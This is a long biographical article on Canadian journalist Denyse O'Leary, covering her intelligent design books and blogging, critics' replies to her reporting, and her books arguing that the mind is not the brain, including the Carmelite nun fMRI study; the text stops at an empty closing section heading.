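# Denyse O'Leary: Canadian journalist, intelligent design author and Mind Matters writer

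## Freelance journalism and the first books, 1971 to 2004

Denyse O'Leary (born March 31, 1950, in Regina, Saskatchewan) is a Canadian freelance journalist, author and blogger. She is known mainly for advocating intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of life and the universe better than unguided processes do. She also defends dualism, the view that the mind or soul is not physical. The main rival view, materialism, holds that everything real, including the mind, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. O'Leary came to these subjects after more than 25 years as a general freelance writer and editor, and later wrote about them for Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site on natural and artificial intelligence.

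### What intelligent design claims

The best-known ID argument comes from Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts and loses its basic function when any one of them is missing. The usual example is the flagellum, the rotating tail many bacteria use to swim. Natural selection can preserve only what already helps an organism, so Behe doubts that it could have assembled a machine that does nothing until the last part is in place. Biologists answer that the parts could have done other jobs earlier, alone or in smaller groups. *A science writer explains her interest in the intelligent design controversy* (O'Leary, 2008) reproduces the formal definition, which largely excludes that answer because it equates a system's basic function with its original one.

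That definition comes from William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who holds that "complex, specified information" is the hallmark of design. American Scientist gives the example of a list of the first hundred prime numbers, whose structure is too complicated to have arisen by chance. *Is God in the Details?*, a review in Claremont Review of Books, outlines his "explanatory filter", which separates design from necessity (the working of physical law) and from chance. To rule out chance, Dembski uses a "universal probability bound" of about 1 in 10^150. He reaches it by multiplying some 10^80 particles in the observable universe by 10^45 possible changes of state per second and by 10^25 seconds, a span far longer than the age of the universe. Applying the bound requires working out how probable a given biological structure is, which depends on how it arose. Twenty parts are hopelessly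 unlikely to fall together at random, but twenty small steps may not be so unlikely if selection preserves each one.

O'Leary adds a third argument, from the astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez, who thinks the Earth is too well placed for both life and astronomy to be there by chance.

Young-earth creationists read Genesis as literal history and put the age of the Earth in the thousands of years. ID authors as a group take no position on its age, and Behe accepts that living things share common ancestors. O'Leary reports from her conversations with him that he could accept a universe with everything encoded at the Big Bang. He disputes the central mechanism of evolutionary theory, natural selection acting on random mutation. ID also differs from the old religious belief that nature's beauty and order point to a creator. Denis Lamoureux insists on this difference in *Intelligent Design*, noting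 that ID theory dates from the 1990s and that ID authors say science can detect the design.

Scientific bodies reject ID as science, partly because of methodological naturalism, the working rule that science looks only for natural causes. The astronomer Owen Gingerich believes in a God of purpose but opposes ID on this ground, because he thinks science deals only with efficient causes, the processes that bring a thing about (*Science and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). Other critics ask only for a testable hypothesis. The philosopher Robert Pennock asked ID authors to say what the designer made, and when, where and how. *Denyse O'Leary on the Meyer controversy*, in The Panda's Thumb, quotes his challenge. Critics also cite the evidence for evolution. A reviewer in *Evolution: Education and Outreach* wrote that every major discovery in biology, genetics and palaeontology since Darwin had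 reinforced his original insight (*Intelligently Discussing Design*, 2008).

Many critics go further and call ID a form of creationism. A writer on the University of Waikato science blog points to the trial over ID in the schools of Dover, Pennsylvania, where evidence showed that a creationist textbook had been clumsily edited into an ID textbook. The trial ended in a 2005 ruling against teaching ID.

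The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, is the intelligent design movement's main organisation. The historian Edward Larson (2004), writing in *Christianity Today*, called its Center for Science and Culture the movement's institutional home over the previous decade. He named the Fieldstead and Stewardship Foundations as the patrons that supported the movement's leading figures and conferences.

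### A general freelance

O'Leary earned an honours degree in English language and literature from Waterloo Lutheran University, now Wilfrid Laurier University, in 1971 and began freelancing the same year. Her entry in the reference series *Contemporary Authors*, *O'Leary, Denyse 1950-*, lists no science degree. She wrote, edited and compiled indexes for publishers, and from 1996 she taught adult night-school classes. She belonged to professional groups including the Canadian Science Writers' Association and the Garden Writers of America. The December 1994 contributor notes in *Books in Canada* described her as a Toronto editor and writer. She sold work to the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and *Canadian Living*, and, according to her profile on 49th Shelf, a site for Canadian books, to *Canadian Bookseller* and *Mystery Magazine*.

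O'Leary told *Contemporary Authors* that she got down to work mainly because she had bills to pay: "I am a professional writer, not a bohemian." She wrote about whatever caught her interest, giving automotive air bags, gardening in small spaces and the intelligent design controversy as examples. She said people liked her short, simple explanations because they lacked the time, energy or education for long ones.

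O'Leary turned to science and religion after researchers near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Maclean's (1997) reported that Dolly was the first mammal to develop from a cell derived from an adult. Several Christian publications asked O'Leary to explain what cloning meant for their readers. She became the "Faith and Science" columnist of *ChristianWeek*, a Canadian interdenominational paper, and wrote on similar topics for *Christianity Today* and *Faith Today*.

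The column led her to ID. By her 2008 account, this was in 1998, when her *ChristianWeek* editor went on vacation and left instructions not to stir up controversy, "so of course I tried". A reader had recommended *Darwin's Black Box*, and she finished it thinking that Behe was either very wrong or very important. She had given a different starting point in 2007. According to the show notes for *Chance Encounter*, an episode of the Discovery Institute podcast ID the Future, she first learned of the dispute from "The Deniable Darwin", a 1996 essay by David Berlinski. Both accounts may be true, if she read the essay first and Behe's book prompted her to write about ID.

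### *Faith@Science* and the Wycliffe booklet

Gordon Shillingford, a Winnipeg publisher mainly of plays, had hired O'Leary to index books. He saw some of her columns and asked her to collect them. The result was her first book on these themes, *Faith@Science: Why Science Needs Faith in the Twenty-First Century*, which came out in 2001 and won a Canadian Christian Writing Award.

Amy Coxon reviewed the book the next year for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity (CBHD), a Christian body in the United States. *A Review of the Book Faith @ Science* (2002) describes its five parts. The first covers moral dilemmas that faster science cannot solve, such as that of Christian couples whose doctors advised them, after in vitro fertilisation, to abort one or more of several foetuses. The second is about the environment and genetically engineered food. The third deals with what Coxon calls the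 myths of evolutionary theory and with the politics of teaching it. The fourth discusses five questions that O'Leary thinks believers must face, including ID, and the fifth covers abortion, the trade in foetal tissue and embryonic stem cells. Coxon warmly recommended the book, especially to readers without much science. In an endorsement on the site of J. Gordon Shillingford Publishing, the dean of an Anglican seminary in Pennsylvania compares O'Leary with C. S. Lewis and credits her with exploding the illusions of scientism, the belief that science can explain everything.

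In 2002 Wycliffe College, an Anglican college in Toronto, published her booklet *Intelligent Design: Beyond Creation vs. Evolution*. According to the college's online summary, O'Leary set out the case for design from the work of Behe, Dembski, Jonathan Wells and the law professor Phillip Johnson, contrasted it with both creationism and "evolutionism", and answered its critics. She also discussed the new questions it raises for believers and unbelievers. The college offered the booklet as a starting point for conversation between friends who disagree.

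### *By Design or by Chance?*

In 2003 O'Leary passed up well-paid educational writing to produce *By Design or by Chance?*, a book surveying the dispute over intelligent design. The Canadian edition came out in 2004, and Augsburg Fortress published the American edition a month later.

In the preface to *By Design or By Chance?*, quoted at length in a Goodreads review, O'Leary says that editors often asked her to write about science, that she had "no clear convictions" on Darwin or design, and that her church required none. She then came to see Darwinism as a theory whose purpose is to exclude design, and so God, from biology, at a time when "the whole universe is screaming DESIGN". She writes that the book is about a slow reorganisation of the sciences around design, against strong opposition.

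The starting point can describe O'Leary in 1998, when she could not yet tell whether Behe was wrong or important, but not in 2003, when she sat down to write. By then she had published a section of essays against the teaching of evolution and a booklet making the case for ID. The publisher also describes her as entering the subject without any wish for controversy, which fits poorly with her story about the vacationing editor.

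O'Leary begins with the meaning and spread of Darwinism, including its social and political offshoots, then discusses young-earth creationism and then ID. She also covers cosmology, the text of Genesis, the search for extraterrestrial life, the monarch butterfly and the teaching of ID in schools. She quotes ID proponents Behe, Dembski and Johnson, as well as their opponents, the biologists Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould and the philosopher Michael Ruse. Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, represents Christians who accept evolution and see it as an elegant way for God to create.

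O'Leary's central argument is based on complexity. Scientists in Darwin's day thought cells were simple building blocks, but biochemists have since found intricate machinery in them. She concludes that a theory developed without knowledge of this machinery is unlikely to explain it. This conclusion is the weak point, because Darwin knew nothing of genes either, and genetics later supplied the account of inheritance that his theory lacked.

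The rest of O'Leary's case is about culture. A reviewer in About Islam's *Origins of Life in Universe* quotes her as saying that Darwin's theory suited the materialistic society of nineteenth-century England. She also calls modernism the unacknowledged religion of tax-supported schools, with Darwinism among its chief teachings, and says that some teachers may not even mention known problems with the theory. If she is right, this would help explain why Darwinism is popular, but it has no bearing on whether Darwinism is true.

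O'Leary answers the charge that ID cannot be falsified with Dembski's reply that critics could falsify it by showing in detail how an unguided process could produce the bacterial flagellum. Such an account would count against ID, but the test leaves all the work to ID's critics, and a gap in the reconstruction of the flagellum's history is not in itself evidence of a designer.

She does report things that ID supporters might have preferred her to leave out. She says that the designer need not be God, and calls this perhaps the thorniest problem the theory poses. She records Dembski's unease with Johnson's "Wedge", a strategy for splitting science from materialism, because wedges break things rather than build them. She also covers the fossil tracks at the Paluxy River in Texas, which creationists had claimed were human footprints beside those of dinosaurs. She explains that dinosaurs walking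 on the whole foot made the prints, and that the creationist John Morris began to withdraw the claim in 1986. She compares this with the "Archaeoraptor" affair, in which *National Geographic* announced a feathered dinosaur in 1999 and retracted it after the fossil proved to be a composite. The two cases are less alike than the pairing suggests, because no other evidence supported the claim about human footprints, while palaeontologists had described genuine feathered dinosaurs from China before the forgery appeared.

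### Reporting or advocacy

Christian writers and ID supporters liked the book. In June 2005 it won two Canadian Christian Writing Awards, one for books on culture and one in a category that included Bible study and theology, as O'Leary (2005) announced in *By Design or by Chance? wins two awards at Write! Canada*. In an endorsement on Goodreads' *By Design Or By Chance?* page for another edition, the American science writer Forrest Mims wanted the book in college and high-school classrooms because it could lead students away from "evolutionary fables". The 2007 podcast notes describe the book as unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with Mims praising it for drawing readers to one side.

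In October 2004, a contributor to The Panda's Thumb, a group blog whose writers defend evolutionary theory, gave his first impression of the book, which he had only begun to review. He thought O'Leary presented the ID argument "without much skepticism" and set up a straw man of the opposing view, often describing Darwinism as if it relied on chance alone.

The charge matters because the title offers readers only two options. A reviewer in *America* (2003), writing about another book on ID, had noted that design theorists call purely natural causes "chance". Natural selection is a natural cause but not chance, because although mutations arise without regard to an organism's needs, selection keeps those that help it survive and reproduce. O'Leary knew this, and in a *ChristianWeek* column of February 2005, which O'Leary (2006) reposted in *Faith and science*, she correctly describes the Darwinian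 process as random changes that natural laws sort. Yet the About Islam reviewer, who admired her book, came away from it describing Darwinian evolution as a completely random process and human life as a long run of lucky dice. One reader's confusion is thin evidence, but it is the confusion that the critic predicted.

*By Design or by Chance?* is best read as advocacy, though O'Leary used a reporter's methods. She interviewed Behe, quoted opponents and included facts that were awkward for her case. But she also stated her conclusion in the preface and defined the rival theory by a desire to leave God out, a motive that many of the scientists who accept the theory do not share. Readers noticed the bias but did not always mind it. One Goodreads reviewer called the book extremely readable and said that it "paints ID in a favorable light".

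Her columns from the months after publication are more openly partisan. In the February 2005 piece, she describes a *National Geographic* article on Darwin as slick public relations and says that many people in the major media need ID to be false.

Her reporting on a dispute in autumn 2004 drew more specific complaints. Stephen Meyer, a leading ID author, had published an article in the *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*, and the society's council disowned it. O'Leary defended Meyer on her weblog for the site Christianity.ca. The Panda's Thumb contributor checked her account and listed errors: she attributed the council's statement to the journal's "directors", put the critics' responses in the wrong order, and wrote that the editor, Richard Sternberg, risked being fired, although he had resigned the editorship in October 2003. Most of these errors are small. The contributor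 also credited her with linking to the scientific critique of Meyer's article, which he said almost no other ID supporter had done.

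## Blogging for the intelligent design movement

O'Leary published her defence of Stephen Meyer on September 21, 2004, in a weblog at the Christian site Christianity.ca. Much of her work over the next two decades was also short, fast commentary on news about evolution and design, first on small sites and later on those of the ID movement.

### The quarrel over Meyer's paper

Meyer's article dealt partly with the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago in which most major animal groups first appear in the fossil record. He argued that evolutionary processes could not account for the history and diversity of life, and proposed design instead. O'Leary took the hostile reaction as a sign of censorship. She wrote that "science journals dare not publish an ID-friendly paper" because Darwinists would attack them from every side.

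She wrote that the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, first denounced the paper, and that "things got worse" because the blog The Panda's Thumb then noticed it. Pim van Meurs, a contributor who checked her account for the blog, replied that she had the order backwards.

The dates support his account. *The "Meyer 2004" Medley* (2004), The Panda's Thumb's list of links on the affair, dates the blog's critique to August 24 and NCSE's first notice to August 27. In that notice, *ID in the spotlight?*, NCSE's staff wrote that the critique was already online. O'Leary also wrote that, "contrary to Eugenie Scott's claim", the society behind the journal had called the article inappropriate, not substandard. Scott, NCSE's director, had given "substandard science" as her own opinion in *The Scientist* on September 3, four days before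 NCSE reported the society's statement, so she can hardly have been describing that statement.

O'Leary accused an outside pressure group of interfering, and argued on an email list that if the editors had made a mistake, their own subscribers should say so. Some already had, and NCSE had heard from a number of the society's roughly 250 members, who were worried about its reputation. The society's council then objected that the journal was almost purely taxonomic and that the article had appeared without the associate editors' knowledge. NCSE's *More on Meyer* records that the editor, Richard Sternberg, maintained that the paper had gone through peer review.

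O'Leary urged readers to pass Meyer's paper on before its opponents found a way to stop them. Van Meurs searched for calls to retract or suppress it, found little to support her, and pointed out that the critics were linking to it. She was probably right that other editors would hesitate to accept such a paper, but fear of criticism is different from censorship, and the criticism was specific. In *Meyer's Hopeless Monster* (2004), published on The Panda's Thumb, three critics objected that Meyer had tried to measure the evolution of body form by counting taxa, the named groups into which biologists sort organisms. They said most palaeontologists had given this up long ago.

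O'Leary did answer one challenge, from Tom Curtis, a member of the email list, who asked her to post the five most offensive personal attacks from the Panda's Thumb articles on Meyer. She replied that someone had once insulted her on the site, that she had had no dealings with it since, and that she would not search it for more. The insult dated from June, two months before the critique of Meyer, so it was not evidence of how the blog had treated him.

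According to The Panda's Thumb, Van Meurs complained that the Discovery Institute had promised a reply to the critique and then quietly withdrawn the promise. He too left something out, because the institute had begun posting a reply, titled "One Long Bluff", by the end of September.

### Post-Darwinist and the Dover ruling

By the end of 2005 O'Leary had her own blog, Post-Darwinist. She also called herself a post-Darwinist, meaning that she accepted evolution but doubted that Darwinism could explain it. She also wrote for a blog at Access Research Network, another ID organisation. In August 2007 Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute interviewed her for ID the Future's *Blogophile* (2007) about blogging. By then she had started a second blog of her own, Mindful Hack, and was contributing to Uncommon Descent.

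She thought of this work as reporting on a story she had spotted early. In 2002 she watched a recording of the 1993 meeting at Pajaro Dunes, California, where Phillip Johnson had gathered scientists interested in ID. She wrote in Post-Darwinist's *Timeline* (2005) that the recording made a deep impression on her, perhaps because it confirmed her news judgement that ID was bound to be a major story.

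In that post, from December 26, 2005, O'Leary reacted to *Kitzmiller v. Dover*. Judge John Jones had ruled earlier that month that ID is not science and that public schools could not teach it, because doing so would bring religion into government. O'Leary admitted that she had not followed the case much, since plenty of competent bloggers were covering it. She posted a timeline from an unnamed correspondent and added her own remarks in brackets.

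The correspondent pointed out that doubters of Darwin had published books after creationism's court defeats in 1982 and 1987, and predicted that "great things" would follow this defeat too. The correspondent also wrote the post's line about being "unaccustomed to letting federal judges do my thinking for me". O'Leary's own remarks are milder. She noted, for example, that Dembski's *The Design Inference* had passed peer review at Cambridge University Press. At the end she wrote, "Yup, journalism is the first draft of history," observing that her prediction of big news by the middle of the decade had held up.

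She was right about the news, but the timeline is a poor answer to the ruling, because a decision about what a public school may teach does not stop anyone from writing books. Jones had also ruled on whether ID is science, and neither O'Leary nor her correspondent addressed the reasons in his 139-page opinion. In Why Evolution Is True's *Intelligent Design nearly down the drain* (2023), the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that ID "pretty much died after that" and that banning it from public schools is now the law. This overstates the ruling's reach, because a single district court cannot bind courts elsewhere, although Coyne is right that no later decision has gone the other way.

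### How a typical post works

On the same day, O'Leary pointed her readers to a new piece at Access Research Network, which follows her usual method of describing a news item, adding quotations and then giving her verdict. For four days in August 2005, London Zoo had displayed three men and five women in a wooded enclosure. A spokeswoman said the display was meant to show visitors that "the human is just another primate", and the Associated Press joked that some of the animals now talked back. O'Leary responded in one sentence that the exhibit "actually demonstrated the opposite."

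She supports it with details from the reports. The people on show had swimsuits and London flats to go home to, and an electric fence separated them from the other primates. She then borrows the psychological term "cognitive dissonance", which means the discomfort of holding two conflicting ideas. A smoker, for example, can relieve it by denying that smoking is harmful. In her view, the zoo's visitors did the same when they kept believing that humans are just like apes despite seeing obvious evidence of human difference.

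The argument depends on a change of wording, from "just another primate" in the quotation to "just like apes" in the comment. The first phrase classifies humans by anatomy and descent, while the second is about behaviour and ability, and the swimsuits are evidence only against the second. In fairness to O'Leary, the zoo's use of the word "just" made the two claims easy to confuse.

Another piece she advertised that day, about the neurologist Paul MacLean, departed from this pattern. MacLean had proposed that the human brain consists of three parts, the oldest of them reptilian, and he doubted that crocodiles could play or care for their young. O'Leary praised his hypothesis for being testable, which she called a key sign of a good one, and asked whether the evidence on crocodiles agreed with it.

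### "News" at Uncommon Descent

Dembski started Uncommon Descent in 2005 as a personal blog, posting about four times a day until he tired of it. Around 2008 Barry Arrington, a Denver lawyer, took over and turned it into a non-profit run on donations and volunteer labour. O'Leary became one of its most productive writers, posting under the byline "News". Her posts drew replies from scientists, including the neurologist Steven Novella, who answered two posts in *Uncommon IDiocy at Uncommon Descent* (Novella, 2008).

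The geneticist Joe Felsenstein was another. In 2011 O'Leary called him a "Darwin lobbyist" and quoted several paragraphs of his, introducing them as "on why genetic information requires no intelligence". Felsenstein replied in *Us Darwin lobbyists try to solve the mystery of Uncommon Descent*, on The Panda's Thumb, that the paragraphs were about something else. Meyer had argued that the discovery of "digital information" in DNA gives strong grounds for thinking an intelligence helped produce it. Felsenstein's point was that the phrase just refers to genes that code for proteins, genes for RNA and the sequences that regulate them, all of which biologists already knew about.

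His arguments against Dembski came later in the same 2007 paper. Dembski had proposed a law of conservation under which natural processes cannot generate complex, specified information. He had also drawn on the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no search method beats blind guessing when results are averaged over every possible problem. He inferred from them that natural selection can do no better than chance unless someone has fitted it to its task. The usual reply is that living things do not face every possible problem. In nature, a small genetic change often has a small effect, and selection can build on such changes.

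Felsenstein thought both of Dembski's arguments failed, but he claimed only to have shown that Dembski had no proof that design was necessary, not that design was impossible. O'Leary's introduction is therefore a poor fit for the paragraphs she quoted, and it would overstate even the later part of the paper.

He also objected to her treatment of the biologist Tim Berra, who had compared successive car models to fossils that show "descent with modification". She wrote as if Berra had said that cars have genes and offspring. She could have made the better point that engineers design cars, which makes them an awkward illustration of change without a designer.

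### Evolution News and the charge of misquotation

O'Leary also wrote for Evolution News, the Discovery Institute's news and commentary site. The author note to Salvo's *Earlier than Thought* (2023) lists it among the places where she blogged, along with Uncommon Descent and the magazine site MercatorNet. Uncommon Descent let critics argue in the comments unless Arrington had banned them, but Evolution News takes no comments, as Why Evolution Is True points out.

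The biologist PZ Myers criticized O'Leary on his blog Pharyngula in October 2023, and again in November in Freethought Blogs' *The appalling inanity of Denyse O'Leary*. In October he accused her of stringing quotations together with short explanations that are "often totally at odds with the authorial intent". He was referring mainly to her book *The Spiritual Brain*, but he gave one of her Mind Matters articles as an example.

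That article, Mind Matters' *The Human Mind Has No History* (2023), does not support the charge very well. O'Leary argues in it that human intelligence appeared suddenly, and gives three archaeological finds with long, sourced quotations that match her summaries. The headline of the University of Trento's press release on Neanderthal cooking calls Neanderthals as intelligent as *Homo sapiens*. The report on a 476,000-year-old wooden structure describes advanced woodworking. A study's lead author credits the makers of 1.4-million-year-old limestone balls with the ability to picture a sphere. O'Leary is less careful about a letter in which more than 100 neuroscientists attacked a leading theory of consciousness. She reports that abortion rights were a big issue for them, but quotes no passage from the letter to support this.

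O'Leary's November article on the octopus, published at Evolution News and at Mind Matters as *Will the Octopus Ever Find Its Way Into a Tidy Evolutionary Tree?* (2023), gives Myers a better case. She introduces a quotation from the science writer Ed Yong as being about "gene editing". Yong was describing RNA editing, and in the passage she quotes, he explains that octopuses do this "without altering the genes themselves". Myers did not mention this mismatch, but it is the sort of error he had accused her of a month earlier.

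Myers's November criticism was mostly about facts. O'Leary wrote that octopuses have nine brains, whereas Myers counts one central ganglion, or cluster of nerve cells, and a network of others. She also asked whether advanced intelligence requires a large genome, noting that the octopus has 2.8 billion base pairs of DNA and humans about three billion. Myers answered that the axolotl, a salamander, has 32 billion. His example shows that a large genome is not enough for intelligence, but not whether one is necessary. Crows are evidence that it is not, because they are clever and have genomes of little more than a billion base pairs.

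O'Leary wrote that the octopus is much more closely related to clams than to monkeys, which places it in an evolutionary tree. Yet she concluded that it is anyone's guess whether the octopus will ever fit into a tidy one. The remaining puzzle is how such a distant relative of monkeys became so intelligent.

Myers also objected to the October article's reasoning, writing that O'Leary's examples were all of technology, which plainly has a history in which each step builds on earlier ones. O'Leary had partly anticipated this objection, ending the article by granting that technology has a history but denying that the mind does. In late November, she returned to the subject in Mind Matters' *The Likely Reason the Human Mind Has No History* (2023). She mentioned "a bit of discussion" of her claim but did not name Myers or address the matter of quotations. She argued that technical skill is a poor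 measure of mental capacity, since the builders of the James Webb Space Telescope have better tools than Aristotle had but are not necessarily cleverer.

The distinction is fair, but it weakens her own evidence. If artefacts are a poor guide to their makers' minds, the limestone balls cannot show that a fully human mind existed 1.4 million years ago. She also argues that the mind, like the Pythagorean theorem, is immaterial and so has no history, which assumes what her critics dispute. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, her co-author on a later book, did answer Myers by name in Mind Matters' *How Could Human Consciousness "Evolve"?* (2023), which Evolution News also ran. He argued that Darwinian processes could not have produced human consciousness, but he too did not address the quotations.

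### The closing of Uncommon Descent

Uncommon Descent had closed six months before Myers made his charge. On April 12, 2023, after several weeks of frequent outages, Dembski announced that the Discovery Institute would keep the site as an archive. Dembski and then Arrington had run it separately from the institute until then, though some accounts list it among the institute's own sites. Its exact founding date is uncertain. Felsenstein gives April 2005 in The Panda's Thumb's *Uncommon Descent is dead (or maybe undead)*, while Dembski remembered the summer of that year.

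In *Uncommon Descent* (2023), his Evolution News farewell to the site, Dembski recalled that it had been the leading ID blog for its first few years. Evolution News then overtook it, and videos and social media became more influential than either. He called O'Leary "indefatigable" and crucial to the site's supply of news, and thanked her for a "quick pen and sharp insights". Felsenstein, who had argued with her there as an opponent of intelligent design, also recalled that she wrote many of its posts. The posts and their comments remain in the archive, but readers can no longer reply.

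## Two books arguing that the mind is not the brain

O'Leary's claim that the human mind has no history depends on the mind being immaterial, which she has argued for in two books. She wrote *The Spiritual Brain* (HarperOne, 2007) with Mario Beauregard, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, and *The Immortal Mind* (Worthy, 2025) with Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon at Stony Brook University in New York State.

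It is unclear how O'Leary and her co-authors divided the writing of either book. The research in the first, *The Spiritual Brain*, is Beauregard's, and Quill and Quire's reviewer credits him with the whole argument. The publisher of the second book presents the case as Egnor's, drawn from 40 years of practice and more than 7,000 operations. A reviewer for the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity guessed that O'Leary's work might explain why readers without medical training can follow it. O'Leary writes "Michael Egnor and I argue", so she takes responsibility for the argument as well as the prose.

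### Against the "God spot"

Much of *The Spiritual Brain* replies to scientists who traced religious experience to a gene, a brain region or a magnetic field. Menuge (2009) follows the reply chapter by chapter in *Materialism, We Presume*. The geneticist Dean Hamer had announced a "God gene" linked to "self-transcendence", a trait that psychologists measure by questionnaire. Beauregard and O'Leary answer that Hamer admitted that many genes play a part, and that they explain only a tiny share of the differences between people. They also cite the science writer Carl Zimmer's complaint that the trait could cover anything from joining the Green Party to believing in extrasensory perception.

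The "God module" was a supposed centre for religious feeling in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. According to Scientific American's *God (Neurons) May Be Everywhere*, the idea came from epilepsy patients whose seizures there brought on mystical feelings. Beauregard and O'Leary point to surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia in which 20 to 49 per cent of people reported religious, spiritual or mystical experiences. That is far too many for epilepsy to be the usual cause, but healthy brains might still produce such experiences in some other way.

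Michael Persinger's "God helmet" applied weak magnetic fields over the temporal lobes, and some wearers sensed an invisible presence. Swedish researchers could not replicate the effect, and Beauregard and O'Leary think suggestion probably caused it. Derrick Hassert, reviewing *The Spiritual Brain* for *Christian Scholar's Review*, singled out this chapter for its account of how uncritically the media had covered the helmet.

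These chapters are the best part of the book. Even the reviewer at Patheos, a Christian who disliked the book's "acrimonious tone", agreed that some claims about the neuroscience of religion went beyond the evidence. But he objected to inferring an immaterial soul from the failure of these theories. Neither hydrogen nor oxygen is wet, he wrote, yet nobody thinks God must add a "soul of wetness" to make water. He thought the mind could likewise be an emergent property of the brain, one that the parts have only in combination.

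### Fifteen Carmelite nuns

The book's main original evidence is a brain-imaging study Beauregard published the year before, *Neural correlates of a mystical experience in Carmelite nuns* (Beauregard and Paquette, 2006). He and Paquette scanned fifteen nuns aged 23 to 64, who had belonged to the order for an average of 19 years. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity.

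The nuns had warned that "God can't be summoned at will", so the researchers asked each nun to close her eyes and relive the most intense mystical experience of her life in the order. For comparison, she also relived her most intense state of union with another person during those years. Each task filled two five-minute blocks, with short rests as a baseline. The memory of union with a person always came first, because the researchers feared that the mystical memory would affect the task that followed.

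Compared with rest, the mystical task raised activity in fourteen places, including areas that earlier studies had tied to emotion, visual imagery and the sense of one's own body. Compared with the human memory, it raised activity in six, including the right medial orbitofrontal cortex, which helps register pleasantness, and the right middle temporal cortex. Only the left putamen was more active for the human memory. The nuns rated the two experiences almost equally intense, at 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, so the difference in activity is unlikely to come from one memory being stronger.

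Other features of the study make the result provisional. The tasks always came in the same order, so tiredness or scanner drift could account for some of the difference. The researchers also did not correct for testing tens of thousands of points in the brain, some of which will pass the threshold by chance, although they counted only clusters of at least ten points. They called the work highly exploratory and said its main limitation was its use of remembered experiences. They did not think this serious, because the nuns said that what they felt in the scanner differed from the memory they had used to prompt it.

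The John Templeton Foundation, which pays for research on science and religion, helped fund the study. BioEd Online's *Nuns go under brain scanner* puts the cost at US$100,000 and quotes Richard Sloan of Columbia University Medical Center, who doubted that the study could yield any useful information. It did yield useful information, because activity spread over so many brain regions is hard to reconcile with a single God module.

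This finding does not count against materialism, because a materialist expects an experience that combines memory, joy, imagery and an altered sense of the body to involve many parts of the brain. An intense experience with no matching change in the brain would trouble a materialist, but Beauregard and Paquette did find matching changes. They wrote that the finding "should not come as a surprise", and treated it as a basic assumption of their field that the brain mediates religious experiences as it does all others. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, lists a similarly broad network from another of Beauregard's studies, in which people relived near-death experiences.

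The scans do not support atheism either. Beauregard and O'Leary point out that hitting a home run also has neural correlates, which does not make the home run a delusion. The comparison is fair, though other people can verify a home run. They concede in the book that their findings do not prove that mystics contact a power outside themselves.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Spiritual Brain* (2007) found the book a lively introduction and wrote that the nuns' brain patterns were quite distinct from those of hallucination or autosuggestion and resembled the processing of "real" experiences. The published study cannot show that, because it had no hallucination or autosuggestion condition.

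### Minds that change brains

Beauregard and O'Leary base their positive case on the effects of thought. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz taught patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to turn their attention to other behaviour, and argued that this mental effort rewired their brains. Beauregard and his student Johanne Lévesque found that men could regulate their response to erotic material. Placebos help patients who believe in them. Beauregard proposed, to explain such cases, that mental processes are distinct from neural ones and automatically translate into them.

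Hassert thought this evidence counted against epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states exist but have no effects. He was right, but most materialists are not epiphenomenalists. In a comment reproduced in MindBlog's *The creationists go to war over the brain* (2008), the philosopher Andy Clark replied that if mental states are brain states, a mind changing a brain is "just brains changing brains". Beauregard and Schwartz (2008), in *New Scientist publishes non-materialist neuroscientists' letter*, answered that the changes follow from new information or a new choice of what to attend to, and that these "are not material entities". But a thermostat also responds to information, and it needs no immaterial part to do so.

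Clark had made his comment to *New Scientist*. Gefter's *Creationists declare war over the brain* (2008), written for the magazine, described a symposium at the United Nations in New York where Schwartz announced that the materialist paradigm was breaking down and Beauregard spoke of a "cultural war". Gefter noted that both had signed the Discovery Institute's petition of dissent from Darwinism. O'Leary called the article an "irresponsible hit piece" in Mindful Hack's *5 Finally, an idea! Wow, a real idea! But wait* (2008). Beauregard and Schwartz replied that neither was a creationist and that Beauregard had no ties to the institute.

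They had a point about the label "creationist". In NeuroDojo's *War on two fronts* (2008), a researcher who studies brains and evolution, and who had no sympathy for the movement, called it a misnomer because someone can believe in an immaterial mind without reading Genesis literally. In O'Leary's case, however, the link with ID is direct. The sceptic Doug Mesner found it in the dust jacket blurb, where the publisher asks whether religious experiences come from God or are "merely the random firing of neurons". In *Neurocreationism* (2009), a repost of his review for *Skeptic* magazine, Mesner compared this with the choice between design and chance that ID authors offer, which is also in the title of O'Leary's earlier book. Both choices have the same fault, since neither the firing of neurons nor natural selection is random.

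Mesner also listed evidence that he said the authors had left out. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had given volunteers psilocybin, the active compound in "magic" mushrooms, and produced experiences much like spontaneous mystical ones. Electrical stimulation of the right temporal region had given people the sense of leaving their bodies. Such results are awkward for the authors, who compare the brain to a telephone receiver that goes silent when broken although the caller is still talking. A receiver theory can allow for drugs that alter reception. Brain injuries that alter character, which Mesner also raised, are harder to explain this way, because damage to a telephone does not change the caller's character.

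In November 2008 O'Leary told a reader that she would comment on the review once it was online. When Mesner posted it the following April, she replied on her blog but declined to argue the points and did not answer his examples. He took this as an admission of defeat, though it was not necessarily one.

Friendlier reviewers thought the book promised too much. Hassert said it did not make the case for the soul that its subtitle promised, partly because the authors use "soul" to mean no more than "mind". Metanexus' *Review of The Spiritual Brain* also called the subtitle misleading, although the Metanexus Institute had helped pay for the nun study. Both reviews recommended the book, as did Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University in Wisconsin, who called it a "welcome salvo" against attempts to discredit religion.

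### The exchange with Steven Novella

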